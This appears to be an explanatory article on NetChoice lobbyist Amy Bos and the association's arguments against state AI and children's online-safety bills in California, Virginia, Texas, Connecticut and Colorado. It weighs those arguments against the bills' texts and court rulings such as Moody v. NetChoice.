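# Amy Bos and NetChoice's testimony against state AI and online-safety bills

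## Who Amy Bos is and whom NetChoice represents

Amy Bos is an American lobbyist and the vice president of government affairs at NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies in Washington, D.C. She represents the association before state legislatures, Congress and federal agencies. Much of her recent work has gone into opposing state bills that regulate artificial intelligence or children's use of the internet. She and her colleagues mainly argue that state AI laws hold back innovation and repeat existing laws, that AI needs one national rule rather than fifty state ones, and that many of the bills violate the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech from the government.

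### From Congress to the trade associations

Bos spent 16 years as a congressional aide. According to Internet Association's *Amy Bos*, a staff biography from a former employer, she worked for Pete Hoekstra, a Michigan Republican, and in 2006 joined the office of Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican. She was his legislative director and his adviser on Judiciary Committee business, and helped draft bills on immigration, criminal justice, privacy, copyright and patents. In the 2019–2020 Congress, she was a key adviser on the committee's bipartisan investigation into competition in digital markets, which examined Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Amazon and Meta, Facebook's parent company, are members of NetChoice, the association that now employs her.

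She left Congress to run federal technology policy for the National Association of Realtors, the trade body of American estate agents, and then lobbied for the Internet Association, an industry group that shut down at the end of 2021. She joined NetChoice in January 2022 as director of state and federal affairs. NetChoice's announcement of her promotion to vice president is undated, but she was still director on 15 September 2025, when she responded to the Justice Department in *Department of Justice Request for Information on State Laws* (2025), and was vice president by 2 December, when she signed NetChoice's *Statement for the Record* (2025) for a House subcommittee.

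### NetChoice's members and money

NetChoice, founded in 2001, is legally a business league, a nonprofit that exists to advance its members' trade. It may lobby, and donors cannot deduct what they give. NetChoice's *About Us* states the association's mission as making "the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression" and credits light regulation for the internet's success.

Issue One, which campaigns for stronger consumer protections online, lists Alphabet (the parent of Google and YouTube), Meta and X as NetChoice members in *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. As of January 2026, the members also included Amazon, Airbnb, Discord, eBay, Netflix, PayPal, Snap, the self-driving car company Waymo and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The bills NetChoice opposes on chatbots or the most powerful AI models would therefore often regulate the companies that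 fund it. Representing its members' interests is a trade association's job and doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check them against the text of the bills.

The association took in $22.6 million in 2024 and spent $21.5 million, according to Impala's *NetChoice*, a profile in a database of nonprofits. ProPublica's *Netchoice*, which uses tax data, lists revenue of $1.5 million in 2018, $3.2 million in 2020, $14.6 million in 2021, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023. The jump in 2021 coincided with NetChoice's first big speech lawsuits, against Florida and Texas. Nearly all of the revenue came from contributions, but business leagues do not have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders can't tell which members paid or what they paid for.

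NetChoice passes some of its money to other advocacy groups. Issue One found that in 2024 it gave $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a group founded by former senator Rick Santorum and his wife. This was more than three quarters of what Patriot Voices raised that year. The group has campaigned against the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill whose Senate version Bos also attacked in her December 2025 statement. In 2023 NetChoice supplied all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised. Issue One is a critic that takes sides in this debate, but the figures come from tax returns. A legislator who receives letters from several groups against the same bill may be hearing from fewer independent groups than it seems.

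In her testimony against Michigan's SB 760, a children's safety bill, Bos added that NetChoice's views "do not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice members". Her letters may therefore differ from the positions of members such as OpenAI or Meta.

### Letters, hearings and lawsuits

Bos and her colleagues address officials at different stages of a law, both in person and in writing. At a committee hearing, witnesses speak to the legislators considering a bill, who can question them. Written testimony goes to the same committee without questioning, so a claim in it can go unanswered unless an opponent also writes. In Congress, an organisation that is not testifying can submit a "statement for the record", as NetChoice did in December 2025.

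Once both chambers have passed a bill, NetChoice writes to the governor to ask for a veto. By then it is too late to ask for an amendment, so it has to argue that the whole bill is worse than no bill.

A federal agency can ask for public comments even when no bill is pending, and an industry group can use such a request to object to state laws. In August 2025, for example, the Justice Department asked the public to identify state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce, as the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Files Comments on DOJ’s RFI on Burdensome State Laws* (2025) explains.

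Besides the filing that answered this request, Bos signed much of NetChoice's testimony on children's safety and chatbots. In February 2024 she opposed a Minnesota bill in *Minnesota HB 2257* (2024) and, a week later, a Vermont bill in *Vermont S289, an act relating to age-appropriate design code* (2024). The two letters open with nearly the same list of objections, the first being that the bill "Fails to protect a single citizen from harm". As vice president, she wrote to a Washington State senate committee in *Testimony in Opposition* (2026) and to Rhode Island's house in *Rhode Island H 7632, Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2026).

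Some NetChoice letters are signed by Bos's colleagues, including Zach Lilly, the director of government affairs, and Steve DelBianco, the president. NetChoice's *Comment for the Record* (2025), a submission on AI regulation to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, carries the name of Patrick Hedger, the director of policy. NetChoice also lobbies legislators in conversations, which leave no text to examine. VPAP's *NetChoice*, a Virginia register, lists both Bos and DelBianco as NetChoice lobbyists in 2024, with "Privacy/AI" among Bos's subjects.

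If a bill it opposes becomes law, NetChoice often sues. In Arkansas, it asked the governor to veto a bill requiring social media companies to check ages and obtain parents' consent. She signed the bill in April 2023, NetChoice sued in June, and a federal judge blocked the law at the end of August. NetChoice was suing states before the current wave of bills. It won an injunction against a Maine law on minors and online services, which the state repealed in 2010. In 2023 NetChoice set up a Litigation Center, which now has 25 active cases. One of its newest suits, filed on 13 November 2026, challenges a New York law that makes websites display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

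The lawsuits give the testimony extra weight, and Bos uses them. She told the Washington senators that NetChoice came "not as adversaries", but she also warned that laws like the one they were considering "are challenged immediately, preliminarily enjoined, and ultimately invalidated." That is a serious warning for a legislator with a limited budget, but it was too sweeping when she wrote it. Four months earlier the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had largely refused to block a California law on addictive features in social media. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) interprets that ruling as showing how state laws can survive such challenges.

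### The speech law behind the testimony

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. A platform may delete a user's post because it dislikes the opinion, but a state that orders the platform to delete the post or keep it up has to justify the order in court. How hard that is depends heavily on which test the judge applies.

A content-based law restricts speech because of what it says, as a ban on posts that praise a drug would. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the state needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass this test, and a new law fails if parental controls or the enforcement of an existing law would achieve its goal. Intermediate scrutiny is for laws that burden speech without aiming at its message, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. The state then needs a substantial interest unrelated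 to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option. A good deal of litigation over internet laws is about which of these tests to use.

Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a private person or company to make. New York's warning labels are an example, and NetChoice would argue that some of the notices chatbot bills require are too. Judges are more lenient toward rules that make a business disclose plain facts. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, such a rule fails if it unduly burdens the speaker's own expression. The two sides dispute whether a scripted warning about mental health counts as a plain fact.

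NetChoice usually asks the court for an injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing the law. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case runs, and to get one the challenger must show, among other things, that it will probably win. A permanent injunction comes at the end of the case, if the challenger has won. Because a preliminary injunction rests on a prediction of the outcome, and appeal courts sometimes reverse it, the laws that a lobbyist lists as blocked may not all stay blocked.

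### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

The case NetChoice cites most proudly is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which began with two state laws from 2021. Florida's law barred large platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates, among other things. Texas's law barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from "censoring" posts because of their viewpoint. Censoring included removing, demoting and demonetising posts. Both laws also required platforms to explain removals to users. NetChoice and another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued, and trial judges issued preliminary injunctions against both laws. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida injunction in place, while the Fifth Circuit reversed the Texas one, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech".

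All nine justices agreed to vacate, or cancel, both appeal judgments and send the cases back for a procedural reason. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than its application to one service. To win a facial challenge on speech grounds, the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Nobody had made that comparison. The lower courts had looked at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage but had not asked how the laws would affect direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. The Court told them to work out what each law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the applications that don't.

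Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion went further, to keep the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistake. She drew on older cases in which the Court had stopped states from forcing a newspaper to print a candidate's reply and parade organisers to admit a group whose message they rejected. She reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when the compiler includes nearly everything. In other cases, a shopping mall had to tolerate leafleters and law schools had to admit military recruiters, because neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything of their own by hosting them. An order to carry someone else's speech therefore raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if" it disrupts the host's own expression.

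Kagan reasoned that Facebook and YouTube are like the newspaper when they apply their written content standards to their main feeds. Texas wanted a better balance of opinions on those feeds, but a state may not change a private speaker's message for that purpose. The Court did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny because the Texas law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

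How much of this is binding is disputed. Five justices joined the passages on the Texas law in full. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three, agreed only with sending the cases back and called the rest "nonbinding dicta", remarks unnecessary to the result, as the ABA Journal reported. Alito's label probably understates the passages' force, because lower courts can hardly ignore detailed guidance from a majority of the Supreme Court. But no court has struck down either state's law because of that guidance. In June 2026, five years after NetChoice sued, the Florida trial judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, according to Masnick and Gellis in *ccia*, a page of the technology blog Techdirt.

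Bos describes *Moody* more boldly. In NetChoice's December 2025 statement she dated the decision to 2025 in the text (her footnote has the right year), called the challenges "victories", and wrote that they affirm that states cannot compel platforms to host speech or dictate how they curate it. This is close to Kagan's reasoning about the main feeds, but it leaves out that the judgment set aside the appeal ruling NetChoice had won in Florida. Bos was also wrong to write in her Washington testimony that courts have "consistently held" restrictions on curation to strict scrutiny, because the Court in *Moody* expressly declined to say which test applies.

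The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", without applying the platform's own content standards. This omission matters for state bills on addictive feeds, which target recommendations based on a user's past behaviour.

The decision settles very little about AI. The subject came up in two separate opinions, neither of which was the opinion of the Court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice protected by the First Amendment when it tells a large language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the model to determine what is hateful. Alito, writing for three justices, asked whether moderation decisions made by AI algorithms are as expressive as those made by humans. Neither answered, and both were asking about AI that sorts posts people have written.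 Text that a chatbot composes for a user is different because it involves no selecting or arranging of a third party's speech, and the Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects it.

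## Objections to AI bills in California, Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Between 2024 and 2026 NetChoice opposed major AI bills in four states. Most generally, it argued that lawmakers should punish people who misuse AI, mostly under existing laws, instead of putting new duties on the companies that build or use it. NetChoice made this case first in California and at greatest length in Connecticut. Patrick Hedger signed the Connecticut letters and the California letter names only organisations, so these are the association's arguments more than Bos's own.

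### California SB 1047

California's SB 1047 (2024) covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It defined them as models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon made with the model's help.

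In August 2024, NetChoice and seven other organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill (NetChoice, 2024). They objected mainly that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that a developer can't control what every customer does with a general-purpose product, and that trying to certify outcomes would intrude on users' privacy. They preferred laws that hold bad actors directly responsible, and pointed out that the legislature was already working on several.

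SB 1047 required reasonable care, a familiar legal standard under which a driver who takes such care and still hits someone is usually not negligent. This worry would be reasonable if the bill had required a guarantee of safety. The groups blurred the difference when they described the duty as reasonable care that models "won't create harm".

They also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, and it is relevant to how much a state should give up to prevent the harms. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a state that waits for an example will act only after people have died.

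To support the point, the letter quoted a summary of new research that concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. Even if that was right, it was a poor answer to the bill, because the weapons scenario involved a person misusing a model, and a model that only recombines what it absorbed in training could still help that person.

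The groups' most technical objection concerned the $100 million threshold, which depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute". Large customers negotiate discounts and special terms, so the groups thought an average price would be difficult or impossible to determine. This objection was valid but limited, because the bill let developers make a reasonable estimate themselves and the price mattered only for models whose cost was close to the threshold. The groups had a stronger objection to letting a state agency later revise the definition of a covered model, because a company planning years ahead couldn't know whether the law would apply to it.

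Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so NetChoice's side defeated the liability rule, but California still regulates developers before any harm occurs.

### Virginia HB 2094

Virginia's HB 2094 (2025) would have regulated high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make or strongly influence important decisions about people. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in education, employment, financial services, health care and legal services. Companies that use such systems on customers or applicants, known as deployers, would have needed a risk management plan or a recognised industry framework.

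NetChoice urged Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto HB 2094 in a letter whose online summary names no signatory. It described the bill as "a restrictive regulatory model found in the European Union" that had damaged technology and growth there. The R Street Institute made the same comparison in its own letter to the governor, according to its *Virginia AI bill critics claim economy is at risk, want Youngkin veto*.

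HB 2094 partly resembled the EU's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk and puts heavy duties on uses such as hiring. But the EU law bans some uses of AI and requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a formal conformity assessment before sale, and HB 2094 did neither. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025) noted that the Virginia bill had a reputation as more business-friendly than Colorado's AI law, the most similar US law.

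Privacy advocates disliked HB 2094 for the opposite reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) considered the bill too weak and took the position "oppose unless amended" in its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act*. That February, EPIC supported a tougher Connecticut bill in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025). A governor who heard only that HB 2094 was "European" would have learned very little about what its disclosures would cost or prevent.

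Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. According to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*, he objected to a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", which he thought would weigh most on smaller companies. He also argued that many laws already protected consumers and made companies responsible for discrimination. Two days later Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, quoted the veto to a Texas House committee that was considering an AI bill.

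### Texas HB 149

The Texas sponsor had already dropped an earlier bill that resembled Virginia's. His replacement, HB 149, mainly banned a short list of intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or crime, discriminating unlawfully, and producing child sexual abuse material. It also restricted the government's use of AI to score citizens or identify them from their faces.

In testimony to the House committee, NetChoice called the bill's limits on government abuse and its narrow provision on child sexual abuse material "unobjectionable". It opposed the rules on political viewpoints and the bill's unclear use of the word "intent", and said the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws. NetChoice's online summary of the testimony does not name a witness.

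The viewpoint objection was strong. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* would have barred online services from using AI to block, demonetise or "de-boost" users because of their political speech. Since large platforms moderate with software, this would have revived much of the 2021 Texas law that the *Moody* majority expected to fail when applied to main feeds. The committee later limited the rule to intentional conduct and exempted posts that broke a company's published terms of service, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.

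In the act it passed, the Texas Legislature replaced the viewpoint rule for platforms with a ban on AI built with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights. The ban can hardly affect ordinary moderation, because the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies.

NetChoice feared that developers and deployers would be liable for illegal output that users had prompted. A chatbot's developer knows that somebody will try to misuse it, and a prosecutor might treat that knowledge as intent. Legislators never defined "intent", but they added a defence for companies when another person uses their system in a prohibited way, which removes most of the danger NetChoice described.

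Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In his signing statement, he noted that it was unclear what federal law might eventually require. NetChoice got most of what it wanted on the two specific objections, but other groups also lobbied for changes, and it is unclear from the final text whose arguments succeeded. Not all businesses opposed the bill. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, would have preferred a federal law but still called HB 149 "a sensible, measured approach" in the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025).

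### Connecticut SB 2

Connecticut's SB 2 (2025) was closer to Virginia's bill but had more requirements. Companies whose AI made important decisions about jobs, housing, insurance or health care would have had to test it for discrimination and to keep and publish a plan for reducing the risk. People who received an unfavourable decision would have had a right to an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data.

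NetChoice apparently took no part in the committee stage. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), which summarises testimony from dozens of people and organisations, has no entry for it. Two of its allies from the California letter did testify. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress estimated the cost of compliance at about $224 million. She also argued that nobody can determine whether an automated tool or a human caused a discriminatory outcome. If she is right, victims would find it harder to win a lawsuit under existing law, which is a problem for her own side too.

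In *Letter of Opposition*, sent to Connecticut legislators that spring, Bos (2025) objected to a different bill, HB 6857, which would have required social media companies to verify ages and obtain parents' consent.

The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 by 32 votes to 4 on 14 May, after supporters had removed its most controversial sections. Governor Ned Lamont still thought the bill could drive start-ups out of the state, according to Craven (2025) in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. The bill did not become law.

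### Connecticut SB 5 and the claim that existing law is enough

The 2026 bill, SB 5, dropped the general regime for high-risk systems and regulated several narrower subjects. It gave safety staff at frontier developers whistleblower rights, set rules for companion chatbots and social media feeds, and required employers to tell people when automated tools contribute to decisions about their jobs. It also funded training programmes, a part of the bill that NetChoice liked and wanted legislators to pass separately.

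In testimony for NetChoice dated 3 March, Hedger raised constitutional objections to the bill and objected to a patchwork of state laws (NetChoice, 2026). He also argued that much of the bill duplicated existing law, relying heavily on a memorandum about how current statutes apply to AI, which Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, had released the week before.

Hedger's argument is strong for harms that existing law already covers. Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act forbids businesses from deceiving consumers, whether a person or a machine writes the false claim. It covers fake reviews, deepfakes and exaggerated claims about AI products, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission has sued several businesses over deceptive uses of AI under its own general statute. Anti-discrimination laws apply to biased hiring decisions whatever tool the employer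 used. The state's privacy act gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of some automated profiling, and it requires companies to assess risky data processing in advance. New rules that overlap with these laws but differ from them could leave companies unsure how to obey both.

In *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), the Connecticut Business and Industry Association drew the same conclusion from Tong's memorandum. Tong did not draw that conclusion. The passage quoted in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) limits the memorandum to "the past and present" and refers to creating further protections "through legislative action".

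The argument weakens when one compares SB 5's duties with those older laws one at a time. The whistleblower section is the clearest addition. SB 5, officially the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company may not punish safety staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 2027, keep the employee who made a report informed, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, excluding any director or officer accused in the report.

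Part of this section builds on Connecticut's existing whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a public body. The new protection also covers employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Consumer, privacy and discrimination statutes don't cover such reports, and Hedger identified no existing law in the testimony that does.

He attacked the section as vague instead. In NetChoice's (2026) veto request to Lamont on 6 May, he repeated that "virtually any capable AI system" could present a catastrophic risk under the definition, since someone could always foresee misuse. He was right that the act sets no minimum probability, but it requires a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or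 nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Information publicly available elsewhere doesn't count.

Hedger also worried that developers would struggle to tell whether their systems trigger the whistleblower duties. But those duties depend on computing power and revenue, which a developer knows. The definition of catastrophic risk matters later, in deciding which reports the law protects. By contrast, Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, considered the bar for catastrophic risk extremely high, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026).

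The employment rules overlap more with older law. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe them as focused on transparency, with no duty to assess risks and no separate offence of "algorithmic discrimination". Discrimination law forbids a biased decision but doesn't generally require an employer to reveal that software helped make it. The notice required by the employment rules makes that law easier to use, because an applicant who never learns about the software has little reason to suspect it. Connecticut's privacy act doesn't fill this gap in discrimination law, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

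Hedger's better point on employment was about a clause saying that using an AI tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination claim. He predicted that employers would give up audited tools and go back to human screening, which has its own biases. That could happen if courts refuse to consider evidence of careful testing. A narrower reading is that the clause only stops an employer from blaming its software supplier.

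SB 5 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a method for detecting signs that a user may be suicidal, refer the user to crisis services and publish their protocol. A prosecutor could perhaps use the Unfair Trade Practices Act against a company whose chatbot had encouraged a suicide, but that act does not require companies to prepare for suicidal users. Other parts of SB 5 are also new, including a requirement that employers announcing large layoffs disclose whether AI played a part.

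In May, Hedger cited as further evidence of duplication that many sections of the final bill declare a breach to be an unfair trade practice. This argument confuses a duty with the means of enforcing it. Legislators attached new obligations to an existing enforcement system, which costs less than building another. It is also fairly clear who enforces the chatbot protocol, since the act gives that job to the attorney general alone and rules out private lawsuits.

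Lamont signed SB 5 in May 2026, on the 29th according to Marmor and her colleagues or the 27th according to the law firm Hunton. The veto request probably had little chance. Hedger had reminded Lamont of his administration's doubts about SB 2 and cited Tong's memorandum as proof that the state needed no new law. But Lamont and Tong had written the final bill with Senator James Maroney, according to the governor's announcement, which the local news site DoingItLocal republished.

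### Before the harm or after it

These disputes reflect a disagreement about when the state should step in. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the plainest case for waiting when he testified against SB 2. He wanted to give innovators "the widest latitude possible" and then hold them accountable under "time-tested legal standards". Companies that harm nobody would pay little, and judges would rule on harms that had already happened, so legislators would not have to predict them. SB 1047 shows how difficult such predictions are, since legislators had to choose a size at which a model becomes dangerous, and a smaller model might turn out to be worse.

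This approach works well when victims know about the harm, can identify who caused it and can recover their losses in money, as when fake reviews lead someone to buy a product. It works less well for a job applicant rejected by software she has never heard of, or for people killed in a biological attack, whom money can't compensate and whose families the company responsible might be unable to pay. The case for acting early is strongest in these two situations, which SB 5 addresses with employment notices and a whistleblower channel.

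Punishing misuse also requires a suitable person to punish. The California letter placed responsibility on bad actors, and in Texas NetChoice objected to holding developers responsible for what users prompt. If only the user is liable, a developer has less financial reason to make misuse difficult, and a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a user who is planning a massacre. NetChoice could reply that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, but SB 1047 would have required the same, and NetChoice asked Newsom to veto it.

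## The case for one federal rule, and the dispute over Colorado's AI law

NetChoice's second main argument is about who should make the rules, so it applies even to a state law that adds something useful. Bos set it out most fully in her September 2025 filing to the Justice Department, which covered privacy and age-check laws as well as AI. The four AI measures she named as most problematic were Colorado's SB 24-205, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and New Jersey's guidance on algorithmic discrimination.

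### The patchwork argument

Bos argued that AI services cross state lines, while each state defines the systems it regulates differently and sets its own duties for them. A national company can follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which lets one state, "often California", regulate the whole internet. Or it can work out where each user is and run a different service in each state, which is expensive. Either way, small firms suffer most because they have less revenue to cover the cost. Supporters and opponents both call this the patchwork argument. Bos therefore supported a moratorium on new state AI laws while federal policymakers wrote one national standard.

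The case for one federal rule is strongest for the companies that train large models. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how Congress handled earlier technologies. It finds that preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides state law on the same matter, has worked best in national markets with large economies of scale. Model development is such a market, since a developer pays for training once and then sells the same model everywhere. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has also called state regulation of AI a "second best strategy" to national leadership.

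But Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing six days before Bos, found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI, and most were narrow. For example, 22 states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. States have since passed broader laws, including Connecticut's SB 5, so the finding is less reassuring now than it was in 2025.

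NetChoice's *Congress*, an appeal for a "temporary pause" on state AI laws, cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce warning that the country could lose 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. That estimate extrapolates Colorado's law to the whole country. If every state had the same law, there would be no patchwork, so at best the figure measures the cost of strict rules, and a strict federal rule would cost as much. NetChoice's comparison with Europe has a similar problem, because the EU's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries. A survey in the same appeal is more relevant. A third of small business owners said they would cut back on AI or stop using it if state laws conflicted, though the survey only records what they expect to do.

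### One hiring tool, three sets of rules

Bos's main example was a company that uses one AI hiring tool in several states. In Colorado it would have to assess the tool's impact, in New York it would need bias audits, and in New Jersey it would be liable if the tool disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally.

New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier models, not hiring software, so Bos was wrong to write that it "focuses specifically on AI systems used in employment decisions". Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the bill as a transparency measure that would also bar the release of models posing "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) calls the RAISE Act a stripped-down version of California's SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of it in December 2025. Bos may have been thinking of New York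 City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools.

She was also wrong that Colorado made developers submit to "annual third-party audits". Under SB 24-205, deployers were responsible for the yearly impact assessment and could do it themselves or hire someone. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) found no explicit auditing requirement in the law and contrasted it with New York City's in this respect. Some advocates complained that companies would have too much freedom to declare their own systems fair. Both mistakes made the state laws look more alike in subject and harsher in method than they were, in a filing that urged the Justice Department to act against the "most egregious" examples.

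Bos's example still works if New York City's law replaces the RAISE Act. Under the laws she was describing, an employer that screened applicants with the same program in Denver, New York City and Newark would have needed an audit for New York. Colorado would have required a yearly assessment, notices to applicants, and a way for rejected applicants to correct their data and appeal. New Jersey would have added legal risk but no new paperwork. Colorado accepted an assessment made for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect", but it also required an account of the tool's purpose, data and monitoring. A bias audit alone would probably have been too narrow, so the employer would have paid for some of the same work twice.

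That is a burden, but the employer could have obeyed all three sets of rules at once, and employers already deal with different state laws on wages and leave. State laws would conflict if one required what another forbade. Hedger has warned that attorneys general with opposite politics could create such a conflict. Colorado's law, for instance, did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to make its pool of applicants more diverse, and another state might well object to that. But Hedger did not name two laws that conflict.

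Bos's only example of a company leaving a state was Bluesky, a small social network that blocked Mississippi's internet addresses in August 2025 rather than comply with a state law requiring it to check every user's age. Bos presented this as an effect of "conflicting state requirements", but by her own account Bluesky left because Mississippi's law was too costly and too invasive of privacy for a small platform. No other state's law was involved, and a federal law with the same terms would have imposed the same cost across the country. The episode supports her point about small firms, but it undercuts her claim that companies "simply cannot implement real-time geofencing", because blocking one state's users is a crude form of geofencing.

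### Colorado's law, from passage to replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first US law to regulate high-risk AI systems comprehensively, on 17 May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to run a risk management programme. Only the attorney general could enforce it. In his signing statement, Polis worried about the law's effect on innovation and asked legislators to reconsider whether it should cover unintentional discrimination.

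The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. On 21 August 2025, as legislators opened a special session, NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, joined 18 other people and the think tank TechFreedom in asking them to delay it until August 2027. Their letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), warned that the law's vague definitions would cover everyday tools and that it would overwhelm employers with paperwork. The letter was milder than NetChoice's veto requests elsewhere, and it endorsed the aim of protecting people from unfair decisions. Legislators could not agree on amendments and delayed the law until 30 June 2026.

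Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. Before the group finished, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. NetChoice backed the suit in a statement from Hedger. In July, NetChoice described xAI as a member.

NetChoice made two constitutional arguments. It cited *Moody* to compare building an AI system to editing, and said that Colorado was forcing developers to adopt the state's views on fairness. This argument may have some force for a chatbot's answers, but it is much weaker for software that scores job applicants, because an employer's decision to reject someone isn't editorial speech. NetChoice also invoked the dormant commerce clause, which limits how much states may burden interstate trade. It objected that Colorado would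 regulate developers with no presence in the state if their systems affected "a single Colorado resident", but the law covered only companies that did business in Colorado. The Supreme Court had also weakened this kind of argument in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

The court never ruled on either argument. It paused enforcement because legislators were likely to replace the law, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and no company had to comply with the original.

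SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers more technology than the old law because it applies to any automated tool that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision. But it demands much less. Deployers no longer need a risk management policy, an impact assessment or a yearly review. They must tell people before using such a tool, and someone who gets an unfavourable result can ask for the data, correct it and have a human reconsider the decision. Existing discrimination law applies to the outcome, and a developer isn't liable when a customer uses its product in a way the developer did not intend.

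On 13 July NetChoice tried to narrow the law further through the attorney general's rules. In comments signed by Hedger, NetChoice (2026) asked that a tool be held to "materially influence" a decision only when the person deciding substantially relies on it. The statute counts any factor that is more than trivial, so Weiser would have to read it more narrowly than its words suggest. Hedger also made more modest requests, such as letting the federal notices that lenders already send when they refuse credit satisfy Colorado's law too, which would spare applicants a second letter that tells them little new.

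### Whether lobbying weakened the law

Oduro, the policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, blamed the 2025 delay on "intensive lobbying by business and tech groups". During the special session, consumer advocates supported a bill that would have kept strong protections while easing some duties. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the law's main author, reduced the bill to a change of start date after negotiations failed, particularly over developers' responsibility for what their systems do. Oduro thought the delay gave the industry another session to weaken or repeal the law. Legislators replaced the law with a weaker one in that session, and the privacy group EPIC objected that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

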